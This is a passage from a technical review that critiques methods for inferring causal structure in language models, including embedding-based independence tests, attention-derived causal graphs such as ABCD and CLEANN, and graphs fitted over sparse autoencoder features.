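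Existing tests can't condition on raw text, so embeddings replace the speech and the summary. Independence given the speech provably carries over to independence given its embedding if the embedding keeps all the speech's information about the speaker's attribute, or all its information about the embedded summary. If it keeps neither in full, the lost information acts as an omitted common cause, as the errors of an imperfect topic probe do. The summary's embedding doesn't have to meet such a condition, but a poor one reduces the test's power.

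The converse, that the original null is true whenever the embedded null is, holds only under further conditions. If the speech's embedding somehow contained the speaker's party, the summary could add no information about party, so the embedded null would be true even if the original null were false.

Fitting the speech's embedding on the test data can invalidate the test in two ways. If the fit uses both the summaries and the speakers' attributes, the fitted parameters are a collider, and conditioning on them can create dependence. Even a fit that ignores the attributes makes each embedded speech depend on all the others, so the observations are no longer independent. The test they used, a regression-based test related to the GCM, has no known guarantee for such data. They therefore trained their own embeddings on separate speeches.

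To see how much a lossy embedding affects the test, they kept real speeches and summaries but generated artificial attributes from one embedding of the speech, so the null hypothesis was true. When the test conditioned on that embedding, the false rejection rate for categorical attributes never exceeded about 13%, though each setting had only 50 runs. Leaving the embedding out barely raised the rate when one embedding model had generated the attribute. With another model, the rate for a binary attribute rose from 6% with 1,000 speeches to 48% with 5,000 and 86% with 10,000. Adding an embedding trained to predict the attribute reduced the 86% rate to 38%.

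### The parliamentary speeches

The real data were speeches in the German parliament since 1949, with test sets of about 51,000 speeches for gender and 54,000 for party group. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 wrote the summaries. The table gives the test statistics. A test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis when the statistic is above 1.64.

| Embeddings used | Gender, Gemma | Gender, Qwen | Party, Gemma | Party, Qwen |
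|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four general-purpose embeddings | 24.7 | 34.1 | 34.7 | 51.3 |
| The same four plus one trained to predict the attribute | 4.2 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 18.3 |
| All five for the speech, only the trained one for the summary | 3.5 | 5.4 | 10.7 | 17.5 |
| Only the trained one for both | 4.6 | 6.0 | 12.7 | 20.0 |

All sixteen tests reject conditional independence, and Simnacher and colleagues conclude that the summaries contain information about the speaker beyond the speech. But a lossy embedding can exaggerate the dependence. In the first row, for gender and Gemma, adding one trained embedding reduced the statistic from 24.7 to 4.2, so much of the apparent dependence came from information that the general-purpose embeddings had dropped.

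The remaining dependence could have the same source. Simnacher and colleagues think a large bias is unlikely, because adding the general-purpose embeddings to the trained one barely changes the result. But the bias from lost information grows with the square root of the sample size, and their simulations used at most 10,000 speeches. If the simulated tests that falsely rejected 38% and 86% of the time had used as many speeches as the real gender test, their statistics would have averaged about 3.0 and 6.1. The gender statistics in the last three rows all lie between these values, so this bias could explain them without memorisation. The party statistics are larger, so this explanation is less likely for them, but still possible.

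The extra information could also come from the embedding models rather than the summaries, since the embedding models may have seen parliamentary records in their own training. The speeches are also not independent observations, because the full corpus has about 68 speeches per speaker and speeches by the same person appear in both the training and test sets. The results are therefore weak evidence that the models memorised anything about the speakers.

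### Partial orthogonality

Jiang, Aragam and Veitch (2023), in *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality*, apply the algebra of conditional independence to the embedding vectors of words, without any sample of texts. Two vectors $a$ and $b$ are partially orthogonal given a set of vectors $C$ if

$$\langle a - P_C a,\; b - P_C b\rangle = 0,$$

where $P_C$ projects a vector onto the span of $C$. Let "vegetable" be (1, 0, 0), "eggplant" (1, 1, 0) and "tomato" (1, 0, 1). Eggplant and tomato have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Projecting out "vegetable" leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are orthogonal.

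The entries of an embedding vector are dimensions, not samples, so this condition has no null hypothesis or p-value. It would be a partial correlation of zero if the entries of each vector were centred measurements on a series of texts. This condition and conditional independence share a set of rules. For example, if $a$ is independent of $b$ and $d$ together given $C$, then it is independent of each of them given $C$.

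One of the usual rules guarantees that each variable has a unique Markov boundary, the smallest set of other variables that makes it independent of all the rest. This rule fails when there are more words than dimensions. Jiang and colleagues studied CLIP's embeddings of 49,815 words, far more words than the embeddings have dimensions. Each word's vector is then likely to be an exact combination of other words' vectors, in which case the vectors in any Markov boundary must also combine to reproduce it exactly. Subtracting the word's projection onto those vectors leaves the zero vector, which is orthogonal to every vector.

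They therefore relaxed the definition and looked for a few words that bring to zero the average cosine similarity between the target's remaining part and the remaining parts of other words. The average was 0.128 when the algorithm could choose from three candidate words and 0.008 when it could choose from ten. But positive and negative similarities can cancel in an average, and the algorithm picks the best of up to 1,024 subsets of the ten candidates, which favours low values.

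Projection experiments give better evidence that the geometry reflects meaning. Projecting out a category's name reduced the similarity between words in that category more than between words in different categories. One exception was that projecting out "food" also reduced the similarity between beverages, which makes sense because "food" can include drinks. Projecting out randomly chosen words raised the average relatedness score of each noun's ten closest neighbours from 0.343 to 0.422 on a dictionary-based scale.

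Orthogonality between two directions in a language model does not show that the concepts they represent are independent. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) prove that, under strong assumptions, unconnected concepts get orthogonal directions in a simplified model of next-token prediction. They also found that directions for different concepts in LLaMA-2 were nearly orthogonal. In their simulations, however, the learned directions were nearly orthogonal whether or not the concepts depended on each other. Random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are also nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity that is typically about 0.016 in magnitude.

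### Dependence is not use

Even a valid rejection shows only that two quantities vary together in the data. If a classifier uses only the first coordinate of $H$ and a concept's value is the second, changing the second coordinate doesn't affect the prediction. But a correlation between the two coordinates is enough for a global test to reject independence, and the conditional test will reject too unless the other concepts on the list account for the correlation.

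Conversely, a prediction can be independent of a concept that the model uses, as when the concept's effects along different paths cancel, violating faithfulness. Teneggi and Sulam prove that in three or more dimensions, a linear classifier's weights being orthogonal to a concept vector and its prediction being independent of the concept are separate conditions, and neither implies the other.

The same gap affects conditional probing. Part-of-speech information may remain readable deep in RoBERTa because later layers use it, or because no layer has removed it from the residual stream. For the linear classifiers that Teneggi and Sulam tested on photographs, researchers can determine whether the classifier uses a concept without a statistical test, because adding a small multiple of $c_j$ to $H$ changes the score in proportion to the inner product of $c_j$ and the classifier's weights. A hidden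 state in the middle of a language model has many nonlinear layers after it, so researchers have to change the state and measure the effect on the output to learn whether the model uses the information.

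## Causal graphs inferred from attention matrices

The tests described so far need many texts or images. Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, proposed a method that needs only one text. Attention-based causal discovery (ABCD) infers a separate causal graph for each text by running a constraint-based algorithm on the text's tokens. It takes all the correlations the algorithm uses from the model's attention weights.

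### From attention weights to a causal graph

An attention head computes a value vector for each token. It also gives each token a set of positive weights, summing to 1, over the tokens it can read. The head's output for a token is the weighted average of the value vectors. If the rows of $A$ hold the weights and the rows of $V$ hold the value vectors, the outputs are

$$Z = AV.$$

Each column of $V$ contains one coordinate of the value vectors, with one entry per token, and $A$ multiplies every column in the same way. Rohekar and colleagues treat the columns as repeated draws of a random vector. If $C_V$ is the covariance matrix of these draws, the outputs have covariance $A C_V A^\top$. If the values of different tokens are uncorrelated and all have variance 1, this simplifies to

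$$C_Z = AA^\top.$$

A linear causal model has a covariance of the same form. Let each variable be a weighted sum of its direct causes plus its own noise, so that $X = GX + \Lambda U$, where $G_{ij}$ is the weight of the arrow from $j$ to $i$ and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ scales the noise. Solving for $X$ gives

$$X = (I-G)^{-1}\Lambda U = (I + G + G^2 + \dots)\Lambda U.$$

The term $G^k$ gives the effects along paths of $k$ arrows, so the whole sum gives total effects. If the noise is uncorrelated with variance 1, the covariance of $X$ is $MM^\top$, where $M = (I-G)^{-1}\Lambda$. Rohekar and colleagues match $A$ with $M$ and the value vectors with the noise. An attention weight then represents one token's total effect on another, and the causal graph shows the direct effects. *CausalRec* (2025), a later recommendation system, builds on the same correspondence.

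ABCD converts $AA^\top$ into correlations and tests conditional independence using partial correlations. The discovery algorithm allows for hidden common causes and, like FCI, returns a partial ancestral graph.

Every full-rank covariance matrix is the covariance of some linear causal model, for any ordering of the variables, so the match between the two covariances is not in itself evidence that attention is causal. ABCD's causal claims therefore depend on whether the independences in $AA^\top$ are the same as those in the process that produced the text.

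### A three-token example

Suppose a head reads three tokens, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier ones. (Neither the numbers nor the calculations in this example come from Rohekar and colleagues.)

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&0.5&0\\0.25&0.25&0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad AA^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0.25\\0.5&0.5&0.25\\0.25&0.25&0.375\end{pmatrix}$$

The correlations are 0.71 between tokens 1 and 2, 0.58 between tokens 2 and 3, and 0.41 between tokens 1 and 3. The product of the first two is also 0.41, so the partial correlation of tokens 1 and 3 given token 2 is zero. This holds even though token 3 puts a quarter of its attention on token 1, because token 3's output is half of token 2's output plus half of its own value. The algorithm deletes the edge between tokens 1 and 3 and keeps the other two, which recovers the chain. Token order gives the direction of the arrows,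 which the independences alone do not determine.

Now let the values of tokens 1 and 3 have a correlation of 0.5, with the same attention weights. The covariance of the outputs becomes

$$A C_V A^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5&0.375\\0.5&0.375&0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

and the partial correlation of tokens 1 and 3 given token 2 rises from zero to

$$\frac{0.125}{\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.21875}} \approx 0.38.$$

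A test on the actual outputs would now keep an edge between tokens 1 and 3. The edge would not represent direct influence, because the correlation comes from the values and not from the attention weights. ABCD would still delete the edge, since it computes $AA^\top$ without using the values. It would therefore fail to detect the common source of the two values, although its algorithm is meant to allow for hidden common causes.

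Rohekar and colleagues justify treating the values of different tokens as uncorrelated by appealing to the central limit theorem, but that theorem only explains why sums of many independent terms are approximately normal. The model computes the values $V$ by multiplying the tokens' input embeddings by a weight matrix. Even if the columns of that matrix were independent random directions, two tokens whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.5 would have values with a correlation of 0.5. The values would be uncorrelated only if all the embeddings were orthogonal, which is unlikely after many layers have mixed information between tokens.

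A researcher could estimate $C_V$ from the recorded values instead of assuming it. But a head with 64 value coordinates, a common size, provides only 64 draws, so the estimated matrix has no inverse for texts of more than 64 tokens.

### The assumptions behind the theorem

ABCD's main theorem assumes that a causal model generated each training sequence and that each token's output in the last attention layer uniquely represents that token. The true graph then belongs to the equivalence class that a sound algorithm learns from $AA^\top$. Rohekar and colleagues conclude that errors in the graph come from errors in the attention matrix, and expect the graphs to improve as models do. I think this is too optimistic, for several reasons.

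Outputs may not have the same independences as their tokens, even if each token can be recovered from its output. Let two tokens, $s_1$ and $s_2$, be independent fair coin flips with values 0 or 1, and let their outputs be $Z_1 = s_1$ and $Z_2 = s_2 + 0.4s_1$. The second output can be 0, 0.4, 1 or 1.4, so it always reveals $s_2$, but the two outputs have a correlation of 0.37. Training a model to fill in masked words encourages outputs that identify their tokens, but fine-tuning it to classify sentiment does not.

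Using only the last layer can also miss dependence between tokens. If every token attends only to itself there, $A$ is the identity matrix and the graph has no edges, even if earlier layers have made every token's vector depend on all the others. Rohekar and colleagues treat the earlier layers as providing context that enters the last layer through the values. But if earlier layers have mixed the tokens, the tokens' values will usually be correlated, so the covariance is no longer $AA^\top$.

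Most layers also have several heads. Rohekar and colleagues suggest that each head has its own graph and that the layer is a mixture of them, but the combined output may not satisfy the conditional independences implied by any head's graph. Suppose the three-token example also has a second head in which each token attends only to itself, with independent values of variance 1. The first head's graph is a chain and the second's is empty, so both imply that tokens 1 and 3 are independent given token 2. But the covariance of the summed outputs is $AA^\top + I$, which gives tokens 1 and 3 a partial correlation of 0.11 given token 2. Adding the layer's output to the residual stream has a similar effect.

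*Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026) found evidence that causal information can be spread across heads. It examined TabPFN v2, a transformer that makes predictions from tables, on 300 synthetic causal models with known graphs. For arrows between input features, the average head ranked a true arrow above a false one only 51% of the time in the classification model and 52% in the regression model. The best single heads reached 64% and 65%. A classifier trained on all six heads could detect structure that no single head showed. Training such a classifier requires examples with known graphs, which are not available for ordinary text.

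Finally, a significance test needs a sample size, and an attention matrix does not have one. The usual test of a partial correlation $r$, given $m$ other variables, uses

$$z = \sqrt{n-m-3}\;\mathrm{arctanh}(r).$$

For a partial correlation of 0.3 given one other token, $n = 64$ gives a p-value of about 0.017, so a test at the 1% level would delete the edge. With $n = 128$ the p-value is about 0.0006, and the edge stays. The number of value coordinates may not be a valid choice for $n$, because the coordinates are not guaranteed to be independent draws.

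The choice matters a great deal because attention weights are always positive for tokens that a head can read. Every pair of outputs therefore has a positive correlation in $AA^\top$, however small, and two independent causes of a third token can appear independent only if the test treats a weak correlation as zero. Because the weights are positive, $A$ also can't represent a cause whose total effect is negative.

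### Explaining sentiment and film recommendations

Rohekar and colleagues did not compare their graphs with known causal graphs. They used them to explain predictions, with an algorithm called CLEANN. It looks for a small set of input tokens whose removal changes the model's prediction:

1. It runs the model with the prediction included in the input (for a recommender, by adding the recommended film to the user's history) and learns a graph from the last layer's attention.
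2. It lists sets of tokens that the graph connects to the prediction, starting with single tokens and moving on to larger sets.
3. It removes each set from the input and reruns the model, stopping as soon as the prediction changes.

CLEANN was tested on a BERT model fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. One baseline, Pure-Attention, chose tokens directly by their attention weights. The other, Smart-Attention, added a token only if it narrowed the gap between the original prediction and the runner-up. The table gives the average number of tokens per explanation over 25,000 reviews at each length.

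| Review length in tokens | Pure-Attention | Smart-Attention | CLEANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.52 | 3.62 | 2.82 |
| 30 | 8.88 | 4.63 | 3.48 |
| 40 | 12.71 | 6.03 | 3.58 |
| 60 | 13.14 | 6.41 | 3.53 |

CLEANN's explanations were significantly smaller than the baselines' at every review length, and they hardly grew once reviews were longer than 30 tokens. For one negative review, CLEANN's explanation consisted of "bad" and "but", while the baselines' explanations consisted of "bad" and an irrelevant word, "pizza" or "cinema".

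They also tested BERT4Rec, a model that recommends films from a user's viewing history. CLEANN found a smaller set than Pure-Attention in about 25% of sessions and a larger one in 10%, and the two tied in the rest. Removing CLEANN's set tended to produce a new recommendation that ranked higher in the original top five than the baselines' did, which suggests that it disturbed the other recommendations less.

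Small explanations are useful, but they don't show that the graph is correct. CLEANN accepts a set only if removing it changes the prediction, so every explanation passes this check even if the graph is wrong. The graph only determines which sets CLEANN tries. Given enough computing time, a search through every set in order of size could find the smallest explanation without a graph. For a 60-token review, checking all sets of one to three tokens would mean trying 36,050 sets.

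CLEANN may therefore beat the baselines because it tries several sets of each size, whereas Pure-Attention uses a hill-climbing search. A fairer control would run CLEANN's search on random graphs with the same number of edges. Rohekar and colleagues also advise raising the significance level if no set changes the prediction. This keeps more edges and gives the search more candidates, but the level is then no longer a fixed limit on false edges.

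### Othello and chess

*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to GPT models, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The paper studies two models that other researchers had trained on records of real games, one on about 132,000 Othello games and the other on about 2.9 million chess games. The models learned to predict the next move without being given the rules or the layout of the board.

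The new version divides each row of $A$ by its diagonal entry and sets the result, $D^{-1}A$, equal to $(I-G)^{-1}$, where $D$ is the diagonal of $A$. The division only rescales each variable, so it doesn't change any correlation, partial correlation or test result. If there are no hidden causes, one could also skip the tests and compute $G = I - (D^{-1}A)^{-1}$ directly. In the three-token example, this gives a weight of 1 from token 1 to token 2, 0.5 from token 2 to token 3, and zero from token 1 to token 3. This calculation fails when there are hidden causes, and even without them a researcher would need a rule for ignoring very small weights.

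Rohekar and colleagues learned a separate graph for each head in the last layer, testing at the 1% level. They then gave each graph a confidence score,

$$R = H_{\text{ind}} - H_{\text{dep}},$$

where $H_{\text{ind}}$ is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the p-values at or above 0.01, and $H_{\text{dep}}$ is the entropy of those below it. They reasoned that p-values are spread evenly under independence and cluster near zero under dependence, so a clear structure should have a high score.

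This reasoning is doubtful when there is no sampling noise. In the three-token example, the partial correlation between tokens 1 and 3 is exactly zero, so its p-value is 1. If a larger attention matrix encoded a causal graph perfectly, the p-value for every independence in the graph would also be 1. These p-values would have zero entropy, which lowers the score. A high score may therefore reflect some other property of the attention weights.

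Rohekar and colleagues generated 1,000 random sequences of legal moves for each game, and 10,000 for shorter chess sequences. Unlike in the training games, the moves were not chosen to win. The Othello model's next move was legal 95% of the time on average, but only 88% after 15 moves.

They then compared the confidence scores of Othello sequences that led to legal and illegal moves. When they used every test needed to learn the graph, the average score was higher for legal moves at all six sequence lengths, and the difference was significant at 15, 17, 20 and 22 moves. With only the unconditional tests, it was significant at just one length, so conditioning on other moves seems to add information. But the four significant results are not independent, because the shorter sequences are the openings of the same 1,000 games. The comparison at 15 moves also includes only about 120 illegal moves.

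In both games, the proportion of legal moves rose with the confidence score. The abstract states that the model fails to capture any causal structure when it makes illegal moves, but a difference in average scores does not show this. Unfamiliar positions could both lower the score and make illegal moves more likely, even if the model does not use a causal graph.

A pruning experiment provides stronger evidence that the score measures something relevant. Each of eight heads was scored on 1,000 sequences, giving 8,000 scores. Switching off the lowest-scoring heads left more moves legal than switching off the highest-scoring ones. High-scoring heads therefore matter more for legal play, although the score might just identify heads with more focused attention. Ranking the heads by how focused their attention is would test this.

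None of these experiments measures how often the arrows are right. The rules of Othello would allow this check, because a move's legality depends on discs that earlier moves placed or flipped. Rohekar and colleagues give one example of four moves, numbered 0 to 3, in which the graph correctly shows that move 2 depends on move 0 and that move 3 depends on moves 0 and 1. Comparing the graphs with the rules across all the random games would give the graphs' error rate.

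### Using predictions instead of attention

Transformers can learn causal structure from next-token prediction. In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) trained a transformer on data from known linear Gaussian causal models. The transformer correctly answered counterfactual questions about causal models for which it had seen intervention results but no counterfactual examples. This does not mean that any structure it learned is visible in its attention weights.

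Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, use gradients instead. They train a transformer to predict the next values of several time series from their past values. They prove that, under certain conditions, variable $j$ directly affects variable $i$ after $\ell$ steps exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(X_{i,t}\mid \text{past})}{\partial X_{j,t-\ell}}\right)^2\right] > 0.$$

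This quantity is positive if changing that past value would change the predicted distribution. If it is zero, the past value and the target are conditionally independent given the rest of the past. The Markov condition and faithfulness link this independence to a missing arrow from the past value to the target. The proof also assumes that variables do not affect each other within a single time step, that the model's input goes far enough back, and that hidden variables create no dependence between the target and past values that don't cause it.

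If a hidden variable creates such a dependence, the method can draw a false arrow, as Granger causality can. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, the transformer learned false links when there were hidden variables, and its accuracy fell as more were added. Refining its graph with an algorithm that allows for hidden causes improved the results substantially.

They also tried inferring the graph from attention weights. This worked much better in one-layer transformers than in deeper ones, where the weights provided little information about the structure. They attribute the difference to the mixing of token representations across layers. They did not test ABCD's partial correlations, but their result is a reason to distrust attention weights as a guide to causal structure in a deep model.

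Despite the paper's title, the theorem applies to any model that predicts the distribution accurately. On real data about air quality, traffic and medicine, a simple two-layer network ranked true links above false ones more reliably than the transformer did on two of the three data sets:

| Data set | Transformer | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Traffic | 0.70 | 0.63 |
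| Medical | 0.72 | 0.87 |

The transformer in these tests had only one layer and one head, and its training included a penalty that favoured sparse graphs. Chronos-2, a large pre-trained forecasting model, forecast simulated data well without further training, but the graphs recovered from it were poor. Good predictions may therefore not be enough for the kind of causal discovery that Rohekar and colleagues hope to do with pre-trained models.

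*SEQ2CAUSE* (Math, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between attention and conditional independence tests on a model's predictions. It uses synthetic sequences of 64 events, drawn from 1,000 types, with known causal links. Its method measures how much knowing an earlier event changes the predicted probability of a later one, given the events before it. The method replaces the events in between with random ones, so that only the direct effect remains.

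Math's method reached an F1 score of 91%, and 90% of its links were correct. A baseline that used BERT's attention reached about 50%, and 35% of its links were correct. The comparison is not entirely fair because the two methods used different models. But a simpler measure of changes in predicted probability, using the same model as Math's method, also beat attention, with an F1 score of 69%. Math's method did less well on real vehicle fault records, where the task was to find which error codes caused each failure. It scored 46% against experts' labels, some of which were incomplete.

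Both prediction-based methods infer causal relations among a model's inputs, not among its internal activations. Wang and colleagues' theorem requires variables that can vary separately, so it would not extend to a network's complete set of activations, in which later activations are exact functions of earlier ones.

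## Causal graphs over sparse autoencoder features

A graph whose nodes are tokens or input variables doesn't show how concepts influence each other inside the model. Neurons are awkward nodes for showing this, because many respond to unrelated concepts and a perfect graph over them would only reproduce the model's wiring. SAE features are usually easier to interpret, so some researchers use them as nodes. Others doubt that the switch is necessary, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) makes the case for neurons, as its title indicates. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) addresses the separate question of whether a model's output depends on particular SAE features.

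The two main studies of feature graphs fit all the edges at once by gradient descent and run no independence tests. The number of features is a likely reason. An SAE with 3,072 features has 4.7 million pairs to test, even before conditioning on other features.

### Learning a graph by optimisation

Searching through graphs one at a time is hopeless, since ten variables already allow about $4 \times 10^{18}$ graphs without cycles. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, turned the search into a problem that gradient methods can handle. Their method, NOTEARS, puts the strength of every possible arrow in a matrix $W$, where $W_{ij}$ is the effect of variable $i$ on variable $j$. For a data matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $d$ variables, it minimises

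$$\frac{1}{2n}\|X - XW\|_F^2 + \lambda\|W\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad h(W) = \mathrm{tr}\bigl(e^{W\circ W}\bigr) - d = 0.$$

The squared term measures how badly each variable's parents predict it, and the $\lambda$ term favours graphs with few arrows. The constraint rules out cycles. $W \circ W$ squares every entry so positive and negative effects can't cancel. Each diagonal entry of its $k$-th power sums the weights of all routes that leave a variable and return to it after $k$ arrows, and the exponential combines these powers. If two variables affect each other with strength 0.5, $h$ is about 0.063, and it drops to zero if either arrow is removed.

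The exponential divides the contribution of a cycle of $k$ arrows by $k!$, so long cycles hardly register. Bello, Aragam and Ravikumar (2022), in *DAGMA*, replaced the constraint function with

$$h(W) = -\log\det(sI - W\circ W) + d\log s,$$

which is also zero exactly when there are no cycles, provided $W$ stays small enough relative to the constant $s$. For a cycle of ten arrows with strength 0.9, the NOTEARS function is about 0.0000003 and the DAGMA function, with $s = 1$, is 0.13. DAGMA also runs about ten times as fast.

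Neither method is guaranteed to find the best graph. Zheng and colleagues guarantee only a stationary point, where small changes to $W$ no longer help, and they delete weak edges at the end. Wei, Gao and Yu (2020) proved in *DAGs with No Fears* that solutions of the NOTEARS problem can't satisfy the standard optimality conditions except in a trivial case. The local search they added after the optimisation typically cut the number of wrong edges by at least half.

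### What replaces faithfulness

| Assumption | PC | NOTEARS and DAGMA with squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden common causes | Yes | Yes |
| No cycles | Yes | Yes |
| Faithfulness | Yes | No |
| Linear effects | Only with partial correlation tests | Yes, in the basic version |
| Equal or known noise variances | No | Yes |

Dropping the faithfulness assumption is attractive for a deterministic network. In the earlier sports example, where X determines Y and Z usually agrees with Y, PC deletes the true edge between Y and Z. A least-squares linear regression of Z on X and Y gives X a weight of zero and Y a weight of 0.8, so it keeps the edge.

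But it reverses the other arrow. The true graph, X → Y → Z, has a total squared error of 1.39, while the graph with the arrow from Y to X has an error of 0.59. The true graph's error is higher because X has the largest variance, and a variable with no parents contributes its whole variance to the error.

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) show in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that this is general. With two variables, squared error is always lower for the arrow from the variable with lower variance to the one with higher variance. Suppose $A$ has variance 1 and $B = 0.5A$ plus noise of variance 1. The correct arrow has an error of 2 and the reverse arrow has an error of 2.05. If the researcher records $A$ in units a tenth of the size, the errors become 101 and 81.25, so the reverse arrow now has the lower error. If both variables are rescaled to variance 1, the two errors are equal.

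The same effect explains much of these methods' success in simulations. In typical simulated graphs, variance accumulates along the arrows, and on average over 94% of directed paths run from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. A simple method that sorts variables by variance and then runs regressions did as well as NOTEARS. On standardised data, NOTEARS recovered neither the true graph nor its equivalence class. *Estimation of Structural Causal Model via Sparsely Mixing Independent Component Analysis* (2020) likewise objects that a linear graph isn't identifiable without a further condition, and that equal noise variances are a strong assumption for real data.

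### Delayed and same-step influences

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, get the direction of their arrows from elsewhere. They learn the features and the graph together. If $x_t$ is one layer's activation vector at token $t$ and $z_t$ contains the features, the model is

$$x_t = A z_t, \qquad z_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{L} B_\tau z_{t-\tau} + M z_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

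The matrices $B_\tau$ hold the influences of features from $\tau$ tokens earlier, $M$ holds influences within the same token, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. Training penalises reconstruction error, large noise terms and the number of influences. $M$ has non-zero entries only below its diagonal, so the influences within a token cannot form cycles and training needs no NOTEARS-style constraint.

An early version of the paper borrowed its guarantee from a theorem about nonlinear systems. In the conference version, Song and colleagues show that one of that theorem's assumptions can't hold in a linear model with same-step influences, and they prove a new result. It requires that:

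- the noise terms are independent of each other and over time, and at most one is Gaussian;
- there are no more features than activation dimensions, and the matrix for the longest lag is invertible;
- the influence of past features dies out over time;
- each feature either has no same-step effects or affects at least one feature that no other feature affects.

Under these conditions, the data determine the features up to their order and scale. Without the last one, the features may be mixed together.

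A language model violates at least two of these conditions. The main examples use 3,072 features, but the model has only 768 activation dimensions. The noise terms also can't all be independent. Given the earlier text, everything new at position $t$ depends on a single token from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so the noise vector can take at most about 50,000 values. Sixteen independent noise terms would need 65,536 values even if each term had only two. If the noise is also independent of the earlier text, as the causal model requires, then at most 15 of the 3,072 features could have independent noise.

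### The synthetic tests and the relations found

Song and colleagues first tested the method on data they generated from their own equations, with non-Gaussian noise. With three features, it recovered both kinds of influence accurately. With 128 to 1,024 features and 50 million samples, the true and recovered features had an average correlation of about 0.9. An earlier nonlinear method ran out of memory above 200 features. The larger tests did not measure how many of the graph's arrows were correct.

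They then looked for known patterns in real text, such as legal documents in which "APPEALS" comes before "AFFIRMED". The score was the coefficient for the expected pair divided by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. Their method scored 19.95 on legal text, 8.63 on XML and 2.66 on email, while an ordinary SAE followed by a regression scored below 1 on all three. But the comparison favours a method that penalises large coefficients, because shrinking the millions of other coefficients raises the score. For example, a coefficient of 0.1 scores 0.5 if the standard deviation is 0.2, but 20 if the standard deviation is 0.005.

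The main experiment used 50 million tokens of activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model, for training. Each delayed coefficient is the largest over lags of 1 to 20 tokens.

| Kind | From | To | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed | Official words ("senate", "military") | Formal verbs ("deny", "order") | 0.99 |
| Delayed | Nationality adjectives ("Japanese") | Nouns that follow them ("brands") | 0.81 |
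| Delayed | Official words | Objective adjectives ("continuous") | 0.74 |
| Same step | Volume number in a court citation | Volume and series number | 0.23 |
| Same step | Signals of code formatting | Content of formatted code | 0.16 |
| Same step | Month | Full date | 0.02 |

The direction of the same-step arrows depends on how training happened to number the features. All eight arrows that Song and colleagues list run from a higher-numbered feature to a lower-numbered one, as they must if all the matrix's nonzero entries lie on one side of the diagonal. The paper's equation implies the opposite direction, so the tables probably use the transposed matrix. Because a month is part of a full date, the link between the month and full-date features may only reflect overlapping text.

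### Does 0.81 describe the model or the text?

The coefficient of 0.81 can't be the effect of one feature on the other inside the model, because both features come from the same layer. A layer's output at one position depends on the previous layer's outputs at that position and earlier ones, but never on its own outputs at earlier positions. If a researcher switched off the nationality feature at this layer while the model read "Japanese brands", the noun feature at the same layer would not change, so the true effect is zero. The same-step arrows can't be effects either, because features in the same vector can't affect each other.

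Song and colleagues recorded activations on existing text, where the next word was already fixed. Switching off the feature could change the next input word only if the model were writing its own text, because each word it writes becomes input.

That leaves two explanations for the dependence. In English, nouns follow nationality adjectives, so features that only detect these words would show the pattern even if the model didn't use context. Alternatively, attention in earlier layers may carry information about the nationality forward to the noun. Fitting the same equations to the input embeddings, which contain no context, would help distinguish the two. If the coefficient stayed near 0.81, the text alone could explain the dependence.

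Some other relations clearly reflect the corpus. One links people named Wynne to the word "sat", because Wikipedia biographies report that several of them sat in Parliament. Song and colleagues also note that strongly linked features tend to fire on very similar prompts, as one would expect if the prompts cause both to fire. The researchers did not intervene on the model to test any of the arrows.

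### Causal Concept Graphs

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, wanted to find which features depend on each other when a model reasons. They ran GPT-2 Medium on 300 questions each from ARC-Challenge (science), StrategyQA (implicit reasoning) and LogiQA (logic). For each question, they averaged the residual stream at layer 12 over all tokens. They trained an SAE with 256 features on these averages, keeping only the 13 most active features per question. They then fitted a linear graph to the 64 features that fired most often. They attribute their acyclicity penalty to DAGMA, but its formula is the one from NOTEARS.

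The three graphs have between 226 and 260 arrows. None of these arrows can represent a direct influence inside the model because, as with the 0.81 link, all the features come from one layer.

To evaluate the graphs, Meherab and colleagues introduced the Causal Fidelity Score. Let $C$ hold the feature values for all questions and $W$ the fitted weights, so that $CW$ contains the predicted values. $D_i$ is the set of features to which feature $i$ has an arrow with a weight above 0.01. The effect of feature $i$ is

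$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{j \in D_i}\Bigl\|[CW]_{\cdot j}\big|_{c_i=0} - [CW]_{\cdot j}\Bigr\|_1 .$$

The score compares the 20 features that have the most outgoing arrows against 20 random features. It divides each top feature's effect by a random feature's effect, caps the ratio at 10 and averages the 20 results.

| Questions | Graph | "Tracing" | SAE ranking | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
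| ARC-Challenge | 5.73 | 3.49 | 2.55 | 1.03 |
| StrategyQA | 5.46 | 3.21 | 2.40 | 1.03 |
| LogiQA | 5.77 | 3.45 | 2.49 | 1.03 |
| Average | 5.65 | 3.38 | 2.48 | 1.03 |

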